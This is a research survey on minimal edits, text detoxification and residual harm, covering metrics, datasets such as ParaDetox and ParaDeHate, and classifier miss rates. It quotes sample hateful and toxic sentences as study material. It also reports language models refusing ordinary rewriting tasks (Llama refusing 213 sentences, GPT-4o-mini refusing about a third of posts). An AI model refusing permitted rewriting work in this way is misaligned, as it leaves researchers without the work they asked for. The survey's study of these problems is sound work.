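The case for edits that are easy to review is clearest in programming. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a program with a fault in one line. GPT-5.4 fixed it by deleting five lines and adding 60. The result passed the same five tests as a one-line repair, but a reviewer would have to read all 60 lines to find out what else the new code does.

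Zhu and colleagues made 400 tasks of this kind by inserting one or two small faults into working programs, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. This let them measure only the excess:

$$E(M)=d(M,C)-d(G,C)$$

Here $C$ is the faulty program, $G$ the known small repair, $M$ the model's repair, and $d$ the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer program. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing where they came from. When a majority preferred one repair, they chose the one with the smaller excess in 95% of cases when judging ease of review and 97% when judging faithfulness to the original.

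Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. In grammar correction, by contrast, many of the methods that made models edit less also made them miss more errors. One possible reason for the difference is that each program contained only one or two faults and the model did not have to detect whether anything needed fixing.

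Zhu and colleagues also tried to train models to make smaller repairs. Supervised fine-tuning overfitted to the types of fault in the training examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, worked better on other types. This is a reason to test any model trained on minimal edits with faults that its training data did not contain.

### Scoring repair and preservation together

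An editor can make a text perfectly accurate by replacing it with an encyclopedia article. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that searches the web for evidence about each claim in a model's answer and edits the answer only if the evidence disagrees with it. The paper scores the result on attribution, which is the share of sentences that the evidence supports, and on preservation, which penalises replacing the whole text.

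Preservation has two parts. Human judges decide whether the revision completely keeps the draft's intent, which gives a score of 1 or 0. The other part is based on edit distance in characters. With $y$ as the draft and $y'$ as the revision,

$$P_{\text{Lev}}=\max\left(1-\frac{\text{Lev}(y,y')}{\text{length}(y)},\;0\right),\qquad P=P_{\text{intent}}\cdot P_{\text{Lev}}$$

A revision that changes the intent scores 0 for preservation, however few characters it alters. The overall score is the harmonic mean of attribution $A$ and preservation $P$, $2AP/(A+P)$, which is low if either is low.

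The table gives results for factual answers written by Google's PaLM model. EFEC is an earlier correction system that often reduced a whole passage to one sentence. The first row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the published attribution score for the unedited answers.

| Editor | Attribution (%) | Preservation (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer left unchanged) | 35.4 | 100 | 52.3 |
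| EFEC | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| RARR | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

EFEC produced the best-supported text but received the lowest score. Making no edits would have scored three times as high, only slightly below RARR. On answers from another Google model, LaMDA, the evidence supported 49% of sentences after EFEC's edits and 28% after RARR's, yet RARR again scored higher overall. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that support and preservation may not deserve equal weight. If these figures measured safety instead of support, few developers would choose RARR, because it would have left 72% of sentences unsafe.

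Later systems set thresholds for how much of the original text a revision preserves. *Medico* (2024) describes a fact-correction system that rejects any revision whose character-based preservation falls below a chosen value. *PURR* (2023) uses a similar threshold to classify edits, and labels an edit "huge" if preservation is below 0.5. A fixed minimum makes sense when drafts contain a few isolated errors, but it rules out the large revisions that the worst drafts need.

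Other researchers penalise only unnecessary changes. *FactCorrector* (2026) measures preservation on answers already known to be true, which need no edits. *FActScore* (2023) compares the words a model kept with the words a human editor kept, so a model is not penalised for removing what the human also removed. Zhu and colleagues' excess distance follows the same principle. These measures are fairer to large corrections, but the last two need a reference correction for every draft, a requirement Gao and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

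### Why similarity scores miss changes of meaning

Researchers often compare embeddings instead of counting edits, including in text detoxification, which rewrites abusive messages in neutral language. They usually use cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1 and can fail badly on small changes. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the sentence gave a higher similarity, 0.98, even though it reversed the meaning.

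*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found the same problem with the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People considered "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" almost equivalent to it, but eight of nine embedding models scored the original as closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. In a larger set of sentences, the models ranked the closest paraphrases above negations 77% of the time, but they ranked negations above looser paraphrases in 52% of cases.

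A corrector limited by cosine similarity could therefore reject a harmless rewording and accept the deletion of "not" from "Do not mix bleach with ammonia". In the essay experiment, likewise, an embedding may change little after the swap of "perks" and "cons" that reversed a student's premise, but change a lot when a model makes the prose more formal. The quoted essays are thus better evidence of changed meaning than the distances on the map.

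Researchers have tried to fix these scores. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes embeddings and a metric trained on negated sentences, and Cao gives more weight to the parts of an embedding that respond to negation. Changes to numbers also need attention. Laban and colleagues point out that changing 200 g of butter to 800 g ruins a recipe, while changing it to 0.2 kg makes no difference. They wrote a separate scoring program for each of their 52 fields and found that general similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

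*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) modifies edit distance to weight factual corrections and changes of meaning more heavily than surface edits. The resulting measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the time people spent editing a model's suggestions, compared with 0.59 for ordinary edit distance. The improvement is modest and concerns editing effort, not whether the right content survived.

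### When the draft was not worth preserving

All these arguments for small edits assume that most of the draft is sound. Zhu and colleagues guaranteed this by starting from working programs. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of PaLM's answers by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, and preserved 88% of the text, so most of it must have been usable. They admit that a completely misguided text may need major changes, which their score would penalise heavily.

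The Norlander draft is a text of that kind. Measured in words instead of characters, the preservation score is 0.9 for the edit that replaces "rats" with "people", 0.4 for the revision that blames poverty, and 0 for the denial. The denial also abandons the draft's intent, so its overall score would be 0 even if every judge agreed it was the only safe answer of the three.

Even a factual error can require changes beyond the words that contain it. One of PaLM's answers was that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and can therefore count to five on one hand. RARR corrected the number to four but preserved nearly all of the text, including the conclusion, which was now false.

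Professional editors don't always keep their changes small either. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) recommended that expert editors change 20% to 40% of each model-written answer, but they changed about 70% on average, even though they could skip answers that needed major improvement. Some editors said that rewriting a whole section could work better than editing parts of it. The core content usually stayed the same, so a large edit doesn't always discard what was good in a draft.

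The argument that minimal edits are easier to review also depends on the draft. Marking the changes shows a reviewer where a correction could have introduced new mistakes, but in a harmful draft the worst mistakes may be in the words that stayed the same. If a correction changed "rats" to "people" in "Those Norlander rats steal because it is in their nature", a reviewer who looked only at the marked change would approve it.

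## How well does text detoxification remove harm while keeping meaning?

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic sentence to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning. For example, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" becomes "so why would anyone believe this person?" Researchers developed the task mainly for social media, as an alternative to deleting abusive posts. They treat it as a form of style transfer, which changes how a text is written but keeps its content.

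Text detoxification is the small-edit task that comes closest to correcting a harmful draft. But it only works when the harm comes from a sentence's wording rather than its content, and the people who build detoxification datasets discard most sentences whose content is harmful.

### How ParaDetox came about

For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) collected the first large set of toxic English sentences paired with neutral versions. They took 7,000 sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and a collection of toxic comments released by the company Jigsaw. All were 5 to 20 tokens long, and a classifier had rated them toxic with more than 80% confidence.

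Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site then did three tasks. In the first, three workers per sentence tried to make it inoffensive without changing its meaning, or pressed a button to say they couldn't. In the second, workers judged whether each rewrite meant the same as the original. In the third, workers saw only the rewrite and judged whether it contained offences or swear words. Three to five people judged each rewrite in the second and third tasks, and it entered the dataset only if it passed both checks.

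The dataset contains 12,610 toxic sentences with one to three rewrites each. Workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, though nobody had asked them to edit sparingly. The pay rules may have encouraged this, since workers earned nothing for a rewrite that others thought had changed the meaning. Removing or replacing the most common swear words accounted for 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences and 22% of those to Twitter sentences, but only 3% of those to Jigsaw sentences. Some workers also over-corrected by replacing neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms.

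### The sentences that nobody could detoxify

The other 8,390 sentences, 40% of the total, had no accepted rewrite. The share was 56% for Jigsaw, 34% for Twitter and 29% for Reddit. These figures cover sentences that workers declined to rewrite and sentences whose rewrites failed a check.

A companion dataset, *en non detoxified*, contains about 12,000 samples that workers marked as impossible to rewrite. This number is larger than 8,390 probably because one worker could give up on a sentence that another managed to rewrite. Workers could give one of three reasons: the sentence was not toxic, its meaning was unclear, or removing the insult would change the meaning. Logacheva and colleagues give examples of each reason but no counts.

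The classifier had wrongly flagged some of the sentences in the first group, such as a question about how students of colour can learn in a "toxic environment of white supremacy". The third group includes "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", which has no swear word to remove because the insult is the claim itself. By contrast, workers fixed "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" by changing "idiots" to "people", which removed the insult and kept the claim.

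The Norlander draft has the same problem as the sentence about feminists. Replacing "rats" with "people" keeps an offensive claim, and denying the claim changes the meaning, so neither revision removes the harm while keeping the meaning.

Datasets in other languages have the same gap, and it seems to widen as the text gets more toxic. In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025), a language model screened French sentences from Reddit for whether they could be detoxified, and rejected about half of the highly toxic ones but only 22% of the moderately toxic ones. For Japanese, the annotator considered 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum and rewrote 600. Most of the rest were toxic throughout.

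Sentences that people have been unable to detoxify can still help to detect failures. *DetoxLLM* (2024) describes a system that warns users when a rewrite has changed the meaning. To test the warning, its developers had their model rewrite such sentences, assuming that any rewrite must have changed the meaning. The detector distinguished these rewrites from genuine paraphrases with 79% accuracy.

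### What the joint score rewards

Researchers usually score a detoxified sentence on three scales from 0 to 1. Non-toxicity $T$ comes from a classifier, similarity $S$ from comparing embeddings of the original and the rewrite, and fluency $F$ from a second classifier that judges grammar. The joint score multiplies them for each sentence and takes the average over all $n$ sentences:

$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}T_i\,S_i\,F_i$$

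Multiplying the scores prevents a system from getting a high overall score by doing well on only one measure. A system that copies its input gets a perfect similarity score but a non-toxicity score near zero, and one that replaces every sentence with "Have a nice day" gets the reverse.

Now suppose that a scorer gives the one-word Norlander edit 0.95 on each scale, and gives the denial 0.99 for non-toxicity, 0.60 for similarity and 0.98 for fluency. (All six inputs are invented.) The joint scores are

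$$0.95\times0.95\times0.95=0.86\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99\times0.60\times0.98=0.58$$

The one-word edit, which keeps the prejudice, scores much higher than the denial because the metric rewards keeping the claim. Even with perfect marks for non-toxicity and fluency, the denial would score only 0.60. It would score higher than the one-word edit only if the classifier rated that edit below about 0.65 for non-toxicity, and to do so the classifier would have to count the claim as toxic, as well as the insult.

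The optimisation problem set out at the start required every revision to be safe before closeness was considered. The joint score instead lets closeness make up for toxicity. This is reasonable for comparing systems on sentences whose content is worth keeping, the kind ParaDetox selects, but it is a poor way to choose revisions of a harmful draft.

### Deleting, refilling and paraphrasing

Logacheva and colleagues compared several methods on 671 test sentences. The simplest deletes every word on a list of swear words. Mask&Infill hides the toxic words and has a language model predict replacements from the words around them, and CondBERT does the same with extra controls on tone and content. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence while other models steer it away from toxic words. The last method fine-tunes BART, a small language model, on the ParaDetox pairs.

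Six researchers also judged 200 outputs from some of the methods, marking each output as acceptable or not on each of the three scales. The last column gives the share that passed all three.

| Method | What it changes | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | Nothing | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.02 | not judged |
| Deletion | Removes listed words | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 21% |
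| Mask&Infill | Replaces toxic words | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.48 | not judged |
| CondBERT | Replaces toxic words | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 15% |
| ParaGeDi | Paraphrases the sentence | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 37% |
| Fine-tuned BART | Whatever the training pairs taught it to | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowd workers | Mostly single words and phrases | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 | not judged |

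One test sentence complained that the economies of Venezuela and Iraq were "still shit". Deletion left a sentence that ends at "still". CondBERT, which has to fill the gap, changed the ending to "still exist today", and ParaGeDi changed it to "still intact". Only BART kept the complaint, with "are still bad". In other sentences, CondBERT turned "stupidly inflammatory" into "not necessarily inflammatory", and ParaGeDi turned a refusal to obey into "I'll do what you say".

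Embedding similarity did not capture much of the loss of meaning that people saw. Deletion had a similarity of 0.93, but people judged that it preserved the meaning of fewer than half of the sentences. BART had a lower similarity, 0.86, but people judged that it preserved the meaning of 92.5% of sentences. Logacheva and colleagues found almost no correlation between the automatic joint score and the human one.

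People preferred BART's outputs overall because they kept the original meaning far more often than those of CondBERT and ParaGeDi. But people also judged 17% of BART's outputs still toxic, compared with about 7% for the other two. A developer who cared mainly about remaining harm might have chosen one of those instead, even though they often produced nonsense.

BART also got a higher automatic joint score than the crowd workers, although it was trained on rewrites like theirs. The workers' rewrites were less toxic but also less similar to the originals, which lowered their joint score.

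### Prompted and fine-tuned language models

Larger models write fluently without training for the task, but they can refuse to rewrite toxic text or change too much of it. *Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted and fine-tuned models on the same 671 sentences and counted each refusal as a failure.

| System | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
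| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with five examples | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted with five examples | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| DetoxLLM, fine-tuned on rewrites by ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on ParaDetox | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Crowd workers | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

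The prompted Llama refused 213 sentences. The examples it was given may also explain some of the meaning lost in its rewrites. One example turned a complaint that the Catholic Church welcomes serial rapists more readily than married gay people into "The church is full of unrighteous people".

DetoxLLM trained a model on rewrites from ChatGPT, which tended to rewrite whole sentences, and the model learned to do the same. It removed toxicity as well as people did but kept much less of the original.

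Yu and colleagues built the best system by first training Llama on a fifth of the ParaDetox pairs, after discarding those with low similarity. Llama then generated several rewrites of each toxic sentence. The reward for each rewrite was its similarity to the original plus a weighted score for non-toxicity. This reward closely resembles the test, which is a reason for caution about the system's lead over the crowd workers. On another dataset, whose messages contain usernames, links and emojis, non-toxicity fell to 0.71. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the system handles implicit toxicity badly because its training data contain few examples of it.

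### TextDetox 2025

The 2025 TextDetox competition covered 15 languages, including English, Chinese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The organisers, Dementieva and colleagues, supplied 400 training pairs in each of nine languages and none in the other six. Every language had 600 test sentences. The organisers had asked annotators to rephrase wherever they could and to delete toxic words only as a last resort.

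The contest covered only explicit toxicity. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, explain that each input contained obscene or offensive words alongside neutral content worth keeping. Sarcasm, coded hate speech and passive-aggressive remarks were excluded. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), which describes earlier data for five of the languages, likewise defines toxicity as vulgar or profane language and excludes deep insults and hatred of groups.

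The organisers changed all three parts of the joint score. An output received full marks for non-toxicity if the classifier rated it less toxic than the human reference, and none if it was rated more toxic than the input. The similarity score weighted closeness to the input at 0.4 and closeness to the reference at 0.6. A model designed to evaluate translations scored fluency.

| System | Nine languages with training pairs | Six languages without |
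|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| Dang and D'Elia | 0.685 | 0.643 |
| MetaDetox | 0.685 | 0.609 |
| mT0, fine-tuned for the 2024 contest | 0.675 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| Copying the input | 0.475 | 0.482 |

Dang and D'Elia fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and instructed it to find the toxic words, identify the content, rewrite the sentence and check the result. MetaDetox scored almost as well on the nine languages without any fine-tuning, by prompting a DeepSeek model for several rewrites and picking the best. The organisers concluded that a plain prompt was not enough, but they based this on GPT-4 and other models that newer ones have since surpassed.

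These scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Leaving the text unchanged scores nearly 0.5, compared with 0.02 on the 2022 version of the score. The human references have an advantage because most of the similarity score measures closeness to those same references. Dang and D'Elia also describe generating three candidates and keeping the one with the highest joint score against a reference. This would inflate their result if they used the test references, and it can't be done for a message that nobody has already rewritten.

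For a second ranking, the organisers used a language model as a judge, trained on human ratings from the 2022 and 2024 contests. MetaDetox led the contest entries across the nine languages with 0.812, just below the human references at 0.822, and beat the references in English, Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian. However, the toxicity ratings used to train the judge gave the top mark to any rewrite that was less toxic than the original, even if it was still toxic. For example, changing "rats" to "people" in the Norlander draft would get full marks for toxicity.

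Arshadi Soufiani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying Toxic Communication*, used the fine-tuned mT0 to build a prototype that rewrites rude messages to colleagues, but they have not yet connected it to a workplace chat program. In their examples, it rewrites whole messages, which can change the content. One sarcastic suggestion to ignore the data "again like we did last quarter" became a polite concern about "underusing last quarter's data". The original complaint was about how the team behaved last quarter, while the rewrite is about which data it is using now.

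### A language model in the annotators' place

Hate speech is harder to detoxify without losing meaning, because it attacks people for belonging to a group and the attack is often the point of the message. Yuan, Nie and colleagues built the ParaDeHate dataset for hate speech by having GPT-4o-mini do all three ParaDetox tasks (*LLM in the Loop*, 2025).

They first tried the method on the original ParaDetox sentences and fine-tuned a larger version of BART on the results. Compared with a copy trained on the human rewrites, it scored slightly higher on non-toxicity (0.98 against 0.96) and much higher on fluency (0.91 against 0.71). It scored lower on similarity (0.70 against 0.85), so the model changed the sentences more than people had.

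ParaDeHate started with 11,905 posts from four collections of hate speech. GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite 4,103 of them, and a second prompt recovered 474, leaving 8,276 pairs. About 30% of the posts are therefore missing because the model refused them, but a refusal doesn't mean a post is impossible to detoxify. These counts account for every post, so unless the refusals include rewrites rejected at later stages, the model approved all of its own rewrites. In ParaDetox, people checking other people's work rejected a large share of it.

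Methods that edit single words did worse on hate speech than on the ordinary toxic sentences in ParaDetox. The non-toxicity score for deletion fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and the score for Mask&Infill fell from 0.91 to 0.43. ParaGeDi dropped only from 0.99 to 0.95 and CondBERT from 0.98 to 0.95, but CondBERT's fluency fell from 0.82 to 0.05. BART fine-tuned on ParaDeHate scored 0.95 for non-toxicity, 0.78 for similarity and 0.71 for fluency.

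In the experiment, the method that copies the input unchanged scored 0.31 for non-toxicity, which means the classifier rated nearly a third of the original hateful posts as non-toxic. A rewrite that the classifier rates as non-toxic may therefore still be hateful, and Yuan and colleagues report no human ratings that would show how often this happens.

### Rewriting the text that models learn from

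These scores all measure the rewritten sentences, not whether a model trained on them becomes less toxic. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Detoxification for LLM* by rewriting a collection of hate speech and fine-tuning four older models on the result.

The method prompts a Qwen2.5 model to rewrite each text without toxicity. A smaller model, trained on the hate speech, also predicts the next token at every step. When it rates a token as much more likely than the main model does, the system lowers that token's probability. Finally, the system samples several rewrites and keeps the one with the best average of non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

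Shao and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model by having it continue statements about social groups, 25 times each. The table gives the share of statements for which a classifier rated at least one continuation toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
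|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8 → 30.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9 → 38.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1 → 32.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3 → 35.1 |

Toxicity fell steeply in all four models. It also fell for statements about disability, a subject that Shao and colleagues had kept out of the rewritten text (from 0.40 to 0.19 for GPT2-XL). However, the models' writing became blander, and the variety of word pairs in their output fell by 40% or more.

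The main comparisons don't include a model fine-tuned on unrelated harmless text, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from rewriting hate speech specifically. The same classifier that helped choose the rewrites was also used to grade the models. Shao and colleagues propose the method for pretraining text, but they tested it only by fine-tuning models already trained on ordinary web text.

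Their experiments with parts of the method removed bear more directly on minimal edits, because they show that two sets of rewrites can be almost equally similar to the original hate speech but differ greatly in their value as training data. Rewrites made with the prompt alone had an average similarity to the originals of 0.845, and GPT2-XL trained on them produced toxic continuations for 48% of the statements, little better than before. Adding the step that suppresses toxic tokens left similarity almost unchanged, at 0.847, but cut the toxic share to 26%.

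## What harm or framing survives when the offending words are gone?

A revision with no offensive words can still do harm if it makes a prejudiced claim, relies on a false assumption, presents a slanted choice of facts, or gives bad advice in sentences that each sound reasonable. A small edit can remove some of these problems but not others, and the classifiers that developers often use to decide whether a revision is safe miss many of them.

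### Four kinds of residual harm

The most familiar harm that survives is a hateful claim in polite words, as in the one-word edit of the Norlander draft. Real examples can sound even milder. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) quotes one that its detector classified as harmless: "Women already have the right to vote, so why are you fighting for it?" The question contains no hostile word, but it dismisses every other complaint about inequality.

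Prejudice can survive a complete change of wording. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 restated openly hateful posts in subtler language. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept 375 restatements that had the same target and prejudice as the originals. Polite wording may even help prejudice spread. Dang and D'Elia note that euphemisms can carry dehumanising ideas into everyday speech and gradually normalise hatred.

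A false presupposition is something untrue that a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. Anyone who answers "yes" or "no" to "Have Norlanders stopped stealing?" accepts that they used to steal. The revision that blames poverty has the same fault, because a reader may dispute whether poverty is the reason without asking whether Norlanders steal more than other people.

A writer can mislead readers with true statements by choosing which facts to include and emphasize. *You Are What You Read* (2026), which describes a dataset of biased political news in Hindi, gives the example of a story that reports a rise in a state's crime but omits that the state changed how it records crimes. A writer can also slant a story by ordering its facts, for instance by opening with the conclusion one side prefers.

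Harm can also be spread across a whole answer. Suppose a user who has been coughing for two months and losing weight asks a model what to do. The model replies that most coughs clear up without treatment, that dry air irritates the throat, that honey soothes many people, that stress can cause weight loss, and that it may be worth waiting a few more weeks. Each statement sounds reasonable, but together they encourage someone who should see a doctor to stay at home, and deleting any one of them would not fix the answer.

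### Hate that classifiers miss

In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial services that websites use to screen comments (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). One of their test sets, Civil Comments, contains explicit hate in comments by real people. Another, ToxiGen, contains short machine-generated statements about social groups, and nearly all of its toxic statements avoid open abuse. Half the texts in each set were hateful and half were harmless.

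| Service | Explicit hate missed | Implicit hate missed | Harmless ToxiGen statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 52% | 7% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 36% | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28% | 64% | 16% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 33% | 6% |
| Perspective | 21% | 75% | 1% |

Every service missed more implicit hate than explicit hate. Google's miss rates look good partly because its service flagged so much harmless text. OpenAI's figure for implicit hate may be too low, since the 70.3% accuracy that Hartmann and colleagues report for the same test implies that the service missed about 54%.

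Some of the misses come from where the services set their thresholds for flagging text. Perspective missed three quarters of the implicit hate, but it would score a random hateful statement higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore catch more of the hate but also cause more false alarms.

Language models can also do badly at this task. Gajewska and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on 600 ToxiGen statements about six groups. Asked directly, it recognised 42% of the hateful statements. Giving it examples raised this to 51%, and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 59%. It did best, at 75%, when it could consult simulated members of the targeted group that it built from Wikipedia articles. With all four methods, it flagged fewer than 5% of the harmless statements.

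Implicit hate often depends on background knowledge. A reader has to know about slavery and segregation to see what is wrong with a wish that America would return to how things were in the South. Recognition also varied by target group. When asked directly, Gemini caught 75% of the hateful statements about Black people but only 22% of those about Asians.

Newer models still have this problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that language models miss hate against some groups more often than others, even when only the group in the sentence changes. The models also flag text that isn't hateful. MiniMax, a Chinese model, did this with 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, even though its explanations mentioned that the hate speech was quoted. A judge with this fault might reject a revision of the Norlander draft that mentions the false claim in order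 to deny it.

### What readers notice in a cleaned-up text

The most direct evidence on residual harm comes from *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026), in which 31 people compared two rewrites of each of 60 harmful texts. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote both. For one, Park marked the harmful words and told the model to change only those. For the other, the model could rewrite the whole sentence. The readers did not know which was which.

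Readers chose the wider rewrite more often than the localised edit for 39 of the 60 texts and less often for 15, with no clear winner for the other six. In 36% of the 981 judgements favouring a wider rewrite, the main reason was that the localised edit had not removed enough harm. In another 29%, it was that the wider rewrite reduced toxicity more effectively. Readers who chose the localised edit mostly did so because the wider rewrite changed too much (42%) or because the localised edit kept the meaning better (27%).

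One text used a swear word to call someone a waste of space. The localised edit removed only the swear word, while the wider rewrite said that the person didn't "seem to be contributing much right now". Readers preferred the wider rewrite by 25 to 4. For a text that called someone a liar and a fraud, they preferred the localised edit by 23 to 8, because the wider rewrite turned the accusation into an offer to clear up a misunderstanding. In a third case, the localised edit changed "a dumb comment" to "a thoughtful comment", which reversed the criticism.

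Park found that localised edits did worse against wider rewrites on mild texts than on strong ones, the opposite of what one might expect. Wider rewrites won 26 of the 30 mild texts and localised edits won one, while the 30 strong texts split almost evenly. Nobody had validated the division into mild and strong, so this may not hold elsewhere. The two instructions also differed in more than the size of the edit, because only one identified the harmful words.

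Automatic scores did not reproduce these judgements well. On half of the texts, Park scored each rewrite by a weighted sum of toxicity reduction and similarity to the original. The localised edit won 87% of the time when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity counted, so the winner depended largely on the weights. GPT-4o judged all 60 texts and agreed with the readers on 67% of those where both clearly favoured one rewrite. That was barely better than chance, because both usually chose the wider rewrite.

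Few other experiments use people to judge the harm that remains. For *AraDetox* (2026), three native speakers of Arabic judged separately whether a rewrite had removed the offence, kept the meaning and added anything new. They agreed well on all three questions, with kappa values from 0.72 to 0.80. By contrast, *DetoxLLM* reports success at rewriting implicit hate from ToxiGen based on scores from two classifiers, which may share the weaknesses that Hartmann and colleagues found in commercial classifiers.

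### Neutral wording on Wikipedia

Wikipedia tells its editors to write from a neutral point of view, which includes not stating opinions as facts. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected the original and edited versions of 181,496 sentences that editors had changed to make them more neutral. The editors revised four words per sentence on average, and only one word in 55,503 of the sentences.

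Pryzant and colleagues sorted a sample of 500 edits by hand. In 58%, the editor replaced loaded wording, such as changing "pilfered from" to "based on". In 25%, the edit changed how certain a claim seemed, as when books "revealing" a world conspiracy became books "alleging" one. Another 12% removed assumptions about social groups, such as that a programmer is a man. The rest had nothing to do with bias.

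The researchers then trained two small models on the one-word edits. On test sentences, each model's output matched the editor's exactly about 45% of the time. Crowd workers compared the edited sentences with the originals for bias on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the editors' versions 0.55 points less biased and the better model's 0.47 points less. Deleting the word that a detector had picked out lowered the bias rating by 0.32 points. A one-word edit can therefore remove bias that readers notice.

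Identifying the word to change was difficult. Workers who had passed a test on biased language picked the word the editor had changed in only 54% of sentences, and the best detector picked it in 76%. Pryzant and colleagues say one-word cases are probably among the simplest instances of bias. They also excluded revisions that changed more than one sentence or more than half of the words, or that added references, so their data can't show how often an article needed more extensive changes.

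Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested general-purpose models on sentences from the same collection without further training. The models were poor at telling biased sentences from neutral ones, reaching 64% accuracy with the best prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. They relied heavily on obviously subjective words. When one sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, GPT-4 treated "hypocrite" as the writer's own opinion.

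GPT-4 did better at rewriting sentences already identified as biased. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words that it removed. It added eight words per sentence and removed six, while the editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4. Many of the extra changes concerned grammar and style.

Instructions to change only what was necessary led GPT-4 to leave more of the bias in place, a side effect also seen in grammar correction. With a plain prompt, precision rose from 0.37 to 0.47 and recall fell from 0.77 to 0.67. When GPT-4 criticised the sentence before revising it, precision rose from 0.29 to 0.36 and recall fell from 0.89 to 0.82.

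Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 147 people in the United States to compare GPT-4's more restrained rewrites with the editors' versions. Participants judged GPT-4's rewrites more neutral in about 70% of comparisons and more fluent in 57% to 65%, depending on the prompt. The difference in fluency may have influenced their judgments of neutrality.

Some of GPT-4's rewrites improved on the editor's. A clinic's entry said it "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which makes the claim firmer, while one of GPT-4's versions said the clinic "claims to treat" them. But in another case, GPT-4 removed the word "noted" from a description of a photographer and added that he was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". If scoring only checks for the removed word, this rewrite counts as a success even though the praise remains.

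The raters in this experiment were not Wikipedia editors, and they saw sentences without the surrounding article. They could judge the wording, but they could not tell whether the article left something out.

### Which slants one word can fix

Much of the bias in news articles lies outside the choice of words. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White et al., 2019) examined coverage of 100 events that Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post had all reported. Annotators marked 1,727 passages likely to affect how a reader felt about the people in the story. Of these, 28% were slanted in their wording and the other 72% in their content, usually because they added tangential or speculative details.

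Fox News, for instance, reported that Democratic candidates wanted the government to publish the Mueller report on Russian interference, and mentioned that they were also collecting supporters' email addresses. That detail would be unremarkable in an article about campaigning. Almost half of the slanted content was in quotations, which an editor can cut but can't reword without misquoting the speaker.

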